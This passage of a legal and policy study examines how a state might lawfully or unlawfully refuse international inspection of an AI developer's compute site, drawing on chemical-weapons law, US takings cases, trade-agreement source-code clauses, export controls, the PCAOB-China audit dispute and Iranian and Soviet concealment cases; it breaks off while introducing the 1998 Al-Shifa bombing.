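A state that has promised access can avoid most of these arguments by passing suitable laws in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to adopt the national measures it needs to carry out its obligations (Tanzman and Kellman 2000, *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, deals with governments, but much of the information is in private factories.

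Governments use different methods to make companies report information. Japan requires some manufacturers to keep prescribed diaries of their chemicals as a condition of their permits. When Tanzman and Kellman surveyed the laws, Canada could punish a failure to report with up to five years in prison, while Germany could impose an administrative fine of up to 100,000 marks. Tanzman and Kellman warn that reporting duties without penalties are only encouragement. They also suggest that governments let companies mark confidential information, train the staff who handle it, and punish officials who disclose it wrongly.

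For AI, the Japanese permit is the most useful of these. State A could require any site above a certain number of chips to record each job's start, end and chip count in one file, and its name and settings in another. Inspectors could then read the first file without anyone having to black out the names and settings. D could object to the format when it applied for its permit, but not once inspectors had arrived.

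A 1998 United States law sets detailed rules for chemical inspections. Inspectors and their government escorts normally ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can seek an administrative warrant. To grant one, a judge must find that officials chose the site under reasonable rules, but the government does not need evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection without the owner's consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant, backed by probable cause.

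That condition protects the owner from a search based on a foreign government's hunch, but it could put the United States in breach. The requesting country might have satellite images or an informant's account that it will not show to an American judge. If the judge then refused the warrant, the United States would have failed to provide the access it promised, even if every American official had acted lawfully. An AI agreement should specify what evidence the requesting state must supply and how a domestic court can see it in confidence.

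Once the government has the authority to inspect, the owner has little room to resist. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to wilfully refuse "to permit entry or inspection", or to disrupt, delay or impede an inspection. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison. For D the fine would be almost irrelevant. Its $3 billion of chips lose about $2 million in value each day, so holding out for 29 days would cost at most $725,000 in fines, compared with roughly $60 million in depreciation that it would bear anyway. To be effective at AI sites, the law would have to raise the penalty with the size of the site or let officials stop the chips.

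The act also deals with leaks. A company can sue the United States for compensation if an OPCW inspector's conduct takes its property, and can bring some claims for other wrongs in the federal courts. The government then tries to recover what it pays from the people responsible. This protection is valuable because a small chemical company would struggle to sue an international body or an inspector who had gone home. But the company still has to connect the leak to the inspection, which may be very hard for AI methods. The OPCW also has its own confidentiality rules.

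Under the U.S. Code, the president may also object to an individual inspector whose presence would endanger national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court may review the objection. The convention lets governments reject inspectors in advance, so a state can use this power lawfully. A similar clause would let State A exclude someone who had worked for D's competitor, but it would not justify rejecting every candidate.

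The president's other power is much broader. Under the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019), the president may deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties no such right. A party must accept a challenge inspection, although it may use managed access to protect sensitive equipment and information, and the convention forbids reservations to its articles. American law could therefore allow a president to refuse an inspection that the convention requires, which is the situation Article 27 addresses. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the conflict went untested.

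The American exception covers national security, not trade secrets, but a government could stretch it to cover an AI company, particularly one with defence contracts. Other members may also copy the exception, which could damage the agreement outside the United States. If a state asks for such an exception during negotiations, the other parties should expect no inspections in the cases where they need them most.

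### Whether an inspection takes D's property

In an American court, D might rely on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The clause covers trade secrets, so the company in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* could invoke it. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects AI companies to use the clause more often, because trade secrets law is often the only protection for weights and data methods.

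A court can find a taking in two main ways. If a rule eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property, the court may find a taking without weighing anything else. Otherwise it applies the test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case, and weighs the loss in value, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

In *Monsanto*, a company's claim depended on the terms under which it had submitted its data. The Environmental Protection Agency had promised secrecy only for data submitted during a certain period, and the court held that using that data to approve competitors' products could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted knowing the agency might use or disclose it. The court also upheld a system in which companies first went to arbitration over payment.

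*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the case closest to what D fears. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish them. The federal appeals court struck down the law, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One found a taking because publication would destroy the secret completely. The other thought the total-loss rule should apply only to land, and found a taking under *Penn Central*. Musser calls it the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

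Confidential inspection differs from both cases because D keeps its secret as long as the inspectors don't disclose it. No competitor gets D's chip records, and no agency uses them to approve a rival's product. D could argue that the risk of a leak lowers the secret's value, but a court would probably require more than a general fear of leaks, especially if the inspectors did not see code or weights. An actual leak would strengthen D's claim, though D might have to show that the government was responsible for an international inspector's mistake. The chemical inspections act helps with this problem by giving companies a claim against the United States.

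Inspectors also enter buildings, and D could object to the entry alone. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that California had taken farm owners' right to exclude people by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The farms therefore did not have to prove a large financial loss.

The majority left room for inspections, however. It distinguished isolated trespasses, and also reasonable government searches, which owners never had a right to keep out. The government may also require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or licence, and the court's examples included inspections of nuclear material. A two-day visit to D's site under a warrant seems fairly safe on this reasoning.

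Permanent inspectors would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. MIRI's draft requires continuous monitoring of many facilities, and a court might compare that to the organisers' recurring access to the farms. A government could answer this objection by making access a condition of a licence to operate large clusters. The act governing chemical inspections rules out such conditions in its own field, because it bars officials from making anyone waive a constitutional right in return for a federal contract or benefit. Congress could allow them for AI, but courts would still check that the condition was related and proportionate to the risk.

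If D won, it would usually be entitled to money. Musser recommends that regulators create a procedure for compensation claims, because the Massachusetts law had none and the court struck down the whole statute. Musser also notes that refusing to promise secrecy can reduce the risk of a takings claim. That advice suits rules on public disclosure, but the promise is essential for inspections because it gives D more reason to cooperate. A state should promise secrecy and provide for payment if someone breaks the promise. Even if State A's constitution forbade the inspection outright, State A would still be answerable to the other parties under the Danzig ruling.

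### When a state withholds evidence as a business secret

Governments have asked World Trade Organization (WTO) panels to accept claims without seeing the evidence for them. The panels judge trade disputes between states and have no inspectors, so they rely heavily on documents from each side. In 1998 a panel ruled on Indonesia's programme of tax and tariff breaks for a national car. The United States argued that the programme had led American manufacturers to drop plans to sell cars there, but it did not submit the companies' detailed business plans, citing confidentiality. The panel held that confidentiality did not excuse the missing evidence, and the claim failed.

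In that case, the government that withheld the evidence also had to prove the claim. The aircraft case between Brazil and Canada, decided in 1999, is a better guide to inspections because Canada held evidence about its own conduct. Brazil accused Canada of subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked for details of the financing behind a sale to an American airline and adopted procedures to protect business secrets. Canada considered the procedures inadequate and withheld the details.

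The panel decided it lacked the evidence to find that the sale was subsidised, and Brazil appealed. The WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that governments must answer a panel's request for information, and that a panel may draw an adverse inference when they do not. It added that it might well have inferred that the missing details would have hurt Canada's case, but it found no legal error in the panel's more cautious decision and upheld it.

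Canada therefore lost the argument about its duty but avoided a finding against it on that sale. An inspectorate could face the same problem. If the council is allowed but not required to draw an adverse inference from State A's refusal, a cautious council may not draw one. State A would then do better to withhold logs of a run that broke the limit than to hand them over. The agreement could specify which facts the council will presume if a state rejects adequate protection for its secrets. State A should also have to explain what was wrong with the protection and propose something better.

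### What State A can still argue

Whether State A is in breach depends on the wording of the agreement it signed. If the agreement simply requires access to sites that might hold an undeclared run, State A is in breach. Neither its trade secrets law nor a ruling from its courts excuses the refusal, and D's possible loss falls well short of what a plea of necessity requires. If the agreement has a clause like Article 7, State A may limit what the inspectors see, but it still has to let them add up the operations.

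If State A had only a duty of effort, it would have to show what it did to obtain access. A request to D's lawyers would be weak evidence. An order to preserve the logs, an application for a warrant and a penalty large enough to influence D would be much stronger. Even then, the inspectors might not get an answer, which is a strong reason for drafters to require each state to secure access and let it choose the domestic methods.

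If State A is in breach, it must stop refusing inspection and repair the harm. An injured state may suspend some of its own obligations towards State A, after calling on it to comply and offering to negotiate. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Suspending a limit on training would be dangerous, because it could set off the race that the agreement exists to prevent, and training a model is hard to undo. If the agreement provides for shared research or access to chips, withholding either would put pressure on State A without that risk.

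## When another law forbids disclosure to foreigners

State A could make a stronger argument than its ordinary trade secrets law provides by citing a rule that specifically bars it from showing foreigners what the inspectors want, such as a clause in a trade agreement, an export control or a state secrets law. A domestic rule does not excuse breaking a treaty, but it matters in practice because D's staff may risk prison if they open a file for the inspectors. A conflicting treaty is harder to deal with, because State A might have to break one treaty to comply with the other.

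### Source code in trade agreements

Source code is the text of a program as engineers write it. Some governments demanded to see it before they let foreign software into their markets, and the owners feared that officials would pass it to local competitors. Trade negotiators responded with clauses against such demands. One of the strongest is Article 19.16 of the *United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (USMCA, 2018). The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the trade agreement between the EU and the UK have similar clauses.

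| Agreement | What a government may not do | Exceptions relevant to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for import, distribution, sale or use | Regulators and courts may demand it for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against leaks |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Require access to source code on the same conditions, for mass-market software only | None for inspections, but the clause does not cover software used for critical infrastructure |
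| EU-UK agreement, Article 207 | Require access to source code at all | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators who protect the safety of users online |

All three clauses protect software that belongs to companies from the other member countries. D is a domestic company in State A, so State A would breach none of them by opening D's code to inspectors. The plea is plausible only if a foreign company owns the software, for example if D is the subsidiary of a developer in State B, which has a trade agreement with State A.

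The USMCA and CPTPP clauses apply only when a government makes access a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. A one-off treaty inspection does not obviously impose such a condition. A permit to run a large cluster might, if the holder had to hand over code to get it. State A can avoid the problem by not requiring code for its permits.

Training code is plainly source code, but weights are much harder to fit under the clauses. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result, but engineers don't write weights, and nobody can read a sequence of steps from them. A tribunal would have to interpret the existing text very broadly to cover weights. A developer could argue that weights now do what handwritten code used to do, so a clause meant to protect the valuable part of a program should cover them, which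 is a decent argument for changing the text. Datasets are even less like code, and a log of which chips ran when is only a record.

The exception in Article 19.16 preserves the powers of "a regulatory body or judicial authority of a Party", so it does not cover an international inspectorate, which belongs to no party. State A could close this gap by having its own regulator demand the code and then admit the inspectors under the regulator's authority, with a statute that authorises them to see it. The exception also covers only a "specific" investigation or inspection. An inquiry into one suspected run at one site clearly qualifies, but permanent monitoring of every large cluster might not.

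### If the two treaties really conflict

If the inspectors did need foreign-owned code and no exception applied, the outcome would depend on whether State B had joined the AI agreement. If States A and B had both joined both agreements, the law of treaties would make the later one prevail between them wherever the two were incompatible on the same subject. If State B had not joined the AI agreement, State A would still have to keep its trade promise to State B and allow the other parties to inspect. It would have to break one of these obligations and would be responsible for the breach, so the trade agreement would not excuse a refusal to allow inspection, even if it was the reason for the refusal.

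State B itself would also have to complain, because these clauses create obligations between governments. A government that had joined the AI agreement would look odd suing State A for carrying out the agreement's inspections.

Drafters can prevent the conflict with a sentence that gives the AI agreement priority over its parties' trade agreements. They could also use the USMCA's security exception, which lets a government take measures it considers necessary to fulfil its obligations on international peace and security. If the AI agreement described its inspections as obligations of that kind, every USMCA member would have a good defence, even against a member that had not joined the AI agreement.

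The USMCA's source-code rule could still change. At the agreement's six-year review on 1 July 2026, the United States declined to extend it for another 16 years, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*. The agreement remains in force, but it will be reviewed each year and will expire on 1 July 2036 unless the three governments extend it. The rule was unchanged on 18 October, when ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) reported that the United States and Mexico were expected to hold another round of talks before the end of the year.

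Lobbying on the USMCA's digital rules comes from both sides. The think tank ITIF, in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), counts the protection of source code and algorithms among the agreement's most important commitments and wants higher standards. Rep. Schakowsky's office warned the US trade representative in a letter that technology lobbyists want stronger provisions for hiding AI algorithms from regulators. If a new text covered model weights, or dropped the exception for inspections, a refusal based on the USMCA would be much harder to dismiss.

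### Export controls and data laws

The United States once adopted an export rule with the same threshold as the example case. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The bureau would presume denial of a licence unless the destination was on a list of allies such as Australia, Belgium and Canada, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The requirement was part of the "AI Diffusion Rule", which also sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

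In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement. A state cannot credibly refuse inspection because of a control its own government has stopped enforcing. But a replacement could cover weights again, so inspectors who are refused on this ground should ask for the exact rule in force that day.

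American export law can apply even if nothing leaves the country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States generally counts as an export to that person's home country, and letting the person look at it may be enough. A foreign inspector who read controlled training code on a screen in Texas could therefore put the developer in breach. Chip counts and job times would not raise this problem, because nobody could build or run a model from them.

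Where a control does apply, the government that wrote it can license the disclosure. United States export regulations, for example, contain a standing licence exception for the IAEA's nuclear safeguards and for official inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement could require each party to adopt a similar exception before the first inspection.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, companies that disobey can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose their licences. An international inspectorate may not count as a law enforcement body, but a Chinese company would be unwise to rely on that without asking the authorities. Other provisions require a security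 review before "important data" goes abroad.

Article 36 would stop an inspector only if the Chinese government withheld its approval. The same article requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, so if China had joined an AI agreement, its own law would favour granting access. A government that cites a law of this kind to refuse inspection is therefore choosing to refuse.

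State A would have a better case if the obstacle were another country's law. D might hold weights or chip designs under an American licence that forbids showing them to people of certain nationalities, and State A cannot amend American law. But it can ask the US government for permission, offer to admit inspectors of another nationality, or keep inspectors from seeing the licensed material. If it has tried none of these, the foreign law is probably not the reason for the refusal.

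### How China kept American audit inspectors out

China's dispute with American audit inspectors shows what happens when a government relies on such laws for years. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign ones. Its inspectors read the audit work papers, which hold the notes, calculations and evidence behind an auditor's opinion. The papers can include contracts and customer records that a company would not want competitors to see.

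Many countries had laws that obstructed the PCAOB's inspectors. Skadden's *SEC Approves PCAOB Rule Establishing Framework for Determinations* (2021) mentions laws on state, banking and commercial secrecy, data protection laws, and "gatekeeper" laws under which auditors may hand over papers only through a local regulator. Most governments negotiated a way around these laws, and the PCAOB came to inspect firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Fortune (2022) reported that only mainland China and Hong Kong refused inspections for two decades. Beijing's stated reason was that audit papers might contain state secrets.

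The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes the failed attempts to secure American access to Chinese audit documents. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that restricted this access on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) soon decided that China was not giving it enough access, and the talks stalled.

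Chinese officials seldom had to refuse outright. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* recounts that they insisted on a cooperative agreement before any access, and on reviewing the papers before the Americans saw them. Yet the PCAOB (2021) concluded that they repeatedly took positions that kept such agreements from being completed or fully carried out. State A could likewise accept inspection in principle and never settle the terms.

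### The delisting deadline

Congress penalized refusal in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The PCAOB decides whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms completely. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, then identifies the listed companies that use those firms. If a company is identified three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in its shares, even without proof of fraud.

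The PCAOB's first finding against China and Hong Kong, in December 2021, covered 15 audit firms whose clients included 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion. Trading bans would have begun in 2024, and the Senate had already passed a bill to bring them forward to 2023.

In May 2022 YJ Fischer, the SEC's head of international affairs, called the claim that audit papers could not be produced because they contained national security material "questionable at best", according to *China-Based Companies* (2022). Johnson and Xie (2022) reported in *U.S. SEC official says issues with U.S.-listed Chinese firms remain significant* that Fischer also suggested China take some of its companies off American exchanges. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

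Two weeks later, on 26 August, the PCAOB signed a protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* calls it the most detailed arrangement the PCAOB has reached with any foreign jurisdiction. The governments did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, but the American side described its main terms:

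- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Inspectors see complete work papers without redactions and keep what they need.
- Inspectors can interview anyone involved in the audits and take their testimony.

Under the protocol's "view only" procedures, inspectors read certain sensitive items, such as personal data, in unredacted form but do not take a copy. The same procedures would suit the job names and settings in D's logs. Inspectors could check that D had grouped its jobs honestly without taking a record of its methods.

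The CSRC gave a different account of the protocol, in which Chinese regulators would obtain and transfer the documents and take part in the interviews. Both sides would plan inspections through "thorough communications", and China's data laws would still apply. The American inspectors would work from Hong Kong. The Congressional Research Service warned that these conditions could let China delay inspections or influence what the inspectors saw.

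### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB tested the protocol before relying on it. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong from September to November 2022, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022). They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and deliberately chose kinds of audit to which China had previously denied access, including those of large state-owned companies. They selected five audits at first and added three during the inspection, one of them after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of field work.

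The inspectors read thousands of pages without redactions and got every interview they asked for. They also tested whether they could take documents away by requesting one batch halfway through and another at the end. The Chinese authorities delivered both on time. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which restarted the three-year period. Later that month Congress cut the period to two years.

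The first reports after inspectors gained access, published in May 2023, recorded serious deficiencies in all four audits examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In these audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, which does not mean that the accounts were false. The PCAOB found the number and type of problems consistent with first inspections in other countries, so the audit papers gave no sign that China had been hiding something unusual. The long refusal seems to have protected fairly ordinary bad auditing and a principle about sovereignty, despite the suspicion that such refusals raise.

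In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

Access has continued, though US officials remain wary. In February 2026 SEC chairman Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The inspection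 in Shanghai is a change, since under China's 2022 terms the Americans were to work from Hong Kong. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) noted that the American side had again promised not to lower its standards in China.

### Whether the law changed or the price did

The inspectors' access did not come from a change in Chinese law. The rules on sending data abroad had become stricter when the Data Security Law took effect in September 2021, a year before the inspectors arrived. The CSRC did revise its 2009 confidentiality rules, and Winston & Strawn (2022) listed the April 2022 draft as background to the deal, but the final version took effect only in March 2023, after the first inspections had ended.

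The official view of the papers did change. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) reported that the CSRC, when it announced the deal, said audit work papers "generally do not contain state secrets". Auditors may have learned to keep sensitive material out of the papers, but nothing suggests that this happened suddenly in 2022.

The penalty for refusing better explains why China agreed. The Congressional Research Service judged that the act had probably prompted the agreement, since about 200 Chinese companies worth $1.3 trillion traded on American exchanges. The PCAOB also credited the act, although it had an interest in praising a law that gave it leverage. The timing supports this explanation too. Nearly twenty years of talks had produced little, but less than two years after the act passed, China agreed to terms it had long resisted.

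The threat worked partly because Beijing had an acceptable way to comply. The view-only procedures and the role for Chinese regulators let it agree without appearing to surrender control. It could also withdraw some of its most sensitive companies, and the departure of five state-owned companies from New York reduced what future inspections could reach.

### Rivals without a stock market to withhold

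An AI agreement could not let a developer escape inspection by withdrawing, as a company can by delisting from a US stock exchange. Investors lose little protection if PetroChina stops trading in New York, because Americans can no longer buy its shares there. But if State A could withdraw its most secretive developer from inspection, that developer would become the obvious place for a forbidden training run.

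American pressure also depended on an imbalance, since Chinese companies wanted American capital and the United States could do without their listings. Two rival states that inspect each other have no such advantage, and each can respond to a penalty by closing its own sites to inspectors.

Chips are the closest thing to a substitute for the stock market as leverage. With a four-year chip life, D must replace about 25,000 chips a year to keep its capacity, so a cut in supply would hurt within months. Cutting off chips would work against a state that buys them from members of the agreement, but it would do little against a state that makes its own and nothing against the state that controls the supply. Against those states, the other parties would have to suspend something else of value, such as access to their markets.

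The act's timetable would also be far too slow for AI. In three years, D's site could complete 37 consecutive 29-day runs at the 10^26 limit. An AI agreement would need to measure refusals in days and impose the first penalty before a single run could finish.

The PCAOB's definition of complete access is easier to apply here. Inspectors at D's site could insist on choosing which weeks of logs to examine, reading every entry without redactions and interviewing the engineers who scheduled the jobs. State A could ask for the sensitive columns to be view-only. The inspectorate could then judge, without first deciding what D had trained, whether it had received the promised access.

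## Telling a real company from a false front

When American inspectors were finally allowed to read China's audit papers, they found fairly ordinary bad auditing. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from swabbing a Tehran workshop for five and a half months, hiding undeclared work with uranium. At the time, an outsider would have struggled to tell which government had more to hide, and the inspectors at D's gate have the same problem.

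Commercial cover is a false business identity that hides a forbidden activity at a site. The best-documented example is the Kalaye Electric company's workshop in Tehran.

### The inspections at Kalaye Electric

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 5% or less for power stations and to about 90% for bombs. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. Iran had agreed to report its nuclear material and the facilities that handled it to the IAEA.

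On 20 February 2003 an Iranian exile group publicly named Kalaye Electric as a secret nuclear site. IAEA officials were in Iran over the next two days and asked about it. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005), Iran answered that the workshop was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge parts. According to Iran Watch, a project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, it was reportedly a watch-making business on paper.

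The IAEA described the dispute in a series of reports titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the first in June 2003. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts at the workshop but denied ever testing centrifuges with nuclear material. The IAEA accepted that Iran did not have to declare a plant that only made parts. Citing Iran's promise of transparency, it still asked to visit and to take environmental samples by swabbing surfaces for tiny particles of uranium, but Iran declined.

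In March 2003 Iran let inspectors into part of the workshop but kept one building shut, saying it was a store and nobody had the keys. In May the inspectors saw the whole site but could not take samples. Iran said it would consider allowing samples during a visit on 7–11 June, then refused, and refused again in July. It allowed sampling during a visit on 9–12 August. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, inspectors on that visit saw "considerable modification" of the premises, and Iran said it had converted a store into a laboratory. On 16 September the IAEA told Iran that the samples contained particles of low and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared.

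### What Iran argued

Iran never claimed to be protecting trade secrets at Kalaye. It argued that sampling would become compulsory only once it had an Additional Protocol in force. Article 7 of that agreement lets a state protect commercial information. In June Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told state television that Kalaye was a "non-nuclear location" and that if Iran agreed to sampling, "tomorrow 10 other locations may be named" (Electricity Forum, *Iran reiterates no sampling at alleged nuke plant*). In August a government spokesman did ask for guarantees about "military or strategic secrets", but for nuclear installations in general (RFE/RL, 2003).

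The legal argument was defensible, since the IAEA had asked for the visit as a favour. But it depended on the claim that no nuclear material had ever been in the workshop, and the swabs were the obvious way to check that.

Aghazadeh was right to expect more requests. In July the IAEA asked to see two places near the town of Hashtgerd, and in October it visited three more at an industrial complex in western Tehran. The inspectors saw no enrichment work at the complex, and one of the Hashtgerd sites was mainly an agricultural research centre. The other was a laser laboratory, and Iran later admitted that it had run a pilot plant there for enriching uranium with lasers. State A could reasonably make the same complaint about a voluntary visit, because inspectors will find nothing at some of the sites they ask to see. The fair response is to require inspectors to give a reason for each request.

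### What Iran admitted

In a letter of 21 October 2003, Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride in 1999 and 2002. The tests used 1.9 kg of gas from a shipment that Iran had imported in 1991 and not reported. They involved up to 19 machines and enriched uranium to 1.2%, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report.

The 1.9 kg of gas contained about 1.3 kg of uranium, including about nine grams of uranium-235. That is trivial beside the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA usually counts as a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium. But using the gas changed the legal position. The IAEA concluded that the workshop had held equipment suitable for pilot-scale enrichment, so Iran should have declared the workshop after all.

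When inspectors noticed in March that a gas cylinder was too light, Iranian officials blamed leaking valves, and later added that summer heat in the storeroom might have helped the gas evaporate. In early October they said they had scrapped the centrifuges from Kalaye, but at the end of the month they presented them to inspectors. The IAEA's November 2004 report concluded that Iran had renovated part of the workshop to prevent detection, and listed the refusals in February and March among its steps to conceal the programme.

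### Where the particles came from

The most alarming evidence had a more innocent explanation than the inspectors first feared. Some of the particles were enriched to about 70%, far above the 1.2% that Iran admitted to. Iran said they came from imported centrifuge parts that had arrived contaminated. Enrichment leaves behind depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The samples contained practically none, which supported Iran's explanation.

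In May 2005 another country gave the IAEA centrifuge parts to test. According to the IAEA's September 2005 report, the results on balance supported Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched particles had come from. A year later the IAEA still could not identify the source of the rest, or of the low-enriched particles.

The imported parts largely clear Iran of the suspicion that it had enriched uranium to 70% at Kalaye. They don't excuse the unreported shipment, the secret tests or the false statements, and Iran had bought the parts from a clandestine network. The renovation also hurt Iran's defence, because inspectors could no longer sample the rooms with the equipment in place. It took two years to confirm the part of Iran's story that was true.

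### A commercial secret at a uranium mill

Iran did claim commercial secrecy two years later, in a different inquiry. The IAEA wanted to know how a new company with little experience had managed to design, build and test part of a uranium mill at Gchine, in southern Iran, between 2000 and mid-2001. In August 2005 Iran showed inspectors some of the original drawings. Someone had blacked out the names of the people who made and approved them, the name of the company, the project numbers and the dates. Iran said this was done "to protect the commercial secret".

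A competitor would want the design, which Iran had left visible. The names and dates it had redacted had little commercial value, but they could show who had really built the mill and when. Inspectors should be suspicious when a redaction hides the answer to their question but leaves the commercially valuable information visible. D would raise the same suspicion if it showed its training settings but covered the dates of its jobs.

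Iran had told the IAEA that the contractor, Kimia Maadan, left the register of companies on 8 June 2003. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Gchine Coverup*, studied a dissolution notice from an archive that Israel had seized in Tehran. The notice had a typed date of 7 February 2002, with 8 June 2003 written above it by hand. Its announcement number, 32/40479, directly follows that of an announcement from 7 February 2002 in Iran's official gazette, while announcements from 8 June 2003 had much lower numbers, such as 32/9117. Albright and Burkhard concluded that someone had probably altered the date to support a story that the mill had always been civilian. The American think tank FDD (2018) found in the same archive that Iran had considered several contractors before choosing Kimia Maadan as the "official" one.

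The evidence has weaknesses. An adversary of Iran supplied the archive, Iran denies it ever had a weapons programme, and Albright and Burkhard had not seen the version of the notice that Iran gave the IAEA. The IAEA also found no sign of undeclared mining at Gchine in 2005. Still, a forger would have had to get both the numbering and the date right. The method is cheap and needs no access to the site, so inspectors could use it on D's suppliers and subsidiaries.

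### A warehouse and a drug company

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran kept a secret atomic warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors found man-made uranium particles in samples taken there in 2019 and at two other undeclared sites in 2020. The agency concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 (Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). Nobody outside Iran knows where the contents are now.

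Iran calls Turquzabad an industrial waste depot and says no intact containers left it, according to Iran International. In its 2025 reply to the IAEA, Iran attributed the contamination to "sabotage and/or malicious act". Sabotage is conceivable, since Israeli agents had already removed an archive from a Tehran warehouse, and Iranian media reported that officials had shown the IAEA physical traces of tampering. But a saboteur would have had to plant uranium at several places. In June 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was still complaining that Iran had not given technically credible answers (Shehadi, 2025, *Iran operated three secret nuclear sites until early 2000s, UN watchdog says*).

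Biopreparat was a far more convincing front because much of its business was real. The Soviet government created it in 1973, a year after signing the convention that bans biological weapons, as a civilian organisation to make vaccines and medicines. It did make them, but it also developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons, with money from the defence ministry and a general in charge. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British teams later visited several sites, and in 1992 Russia admitted that the weapons work had continued after the ban.

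Biopreparat, the civilian front for the Soviet biological weapons programme, sold genuine products, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows research on dangerous microbes for vaccines and defence. Asking whether it had customers would therefore not have exposed it. Comparing its capacity with its sales would have been more useful. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said that its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime mobilisation. No civilian product there needed equipment on that scale. Spare capacity alone does not prove that a company is a front, however, because some honest vaccine makers keep it for epidemics.

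### The bombing of Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa 13 days earlier. US officials said the factory was linked to the group's leader, Osama bin Laden, and to the production of VX, a nerve agent. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the plant. A laboratory had found EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX, in the sample. The officials also said they knew of no medicines that the factory sold.

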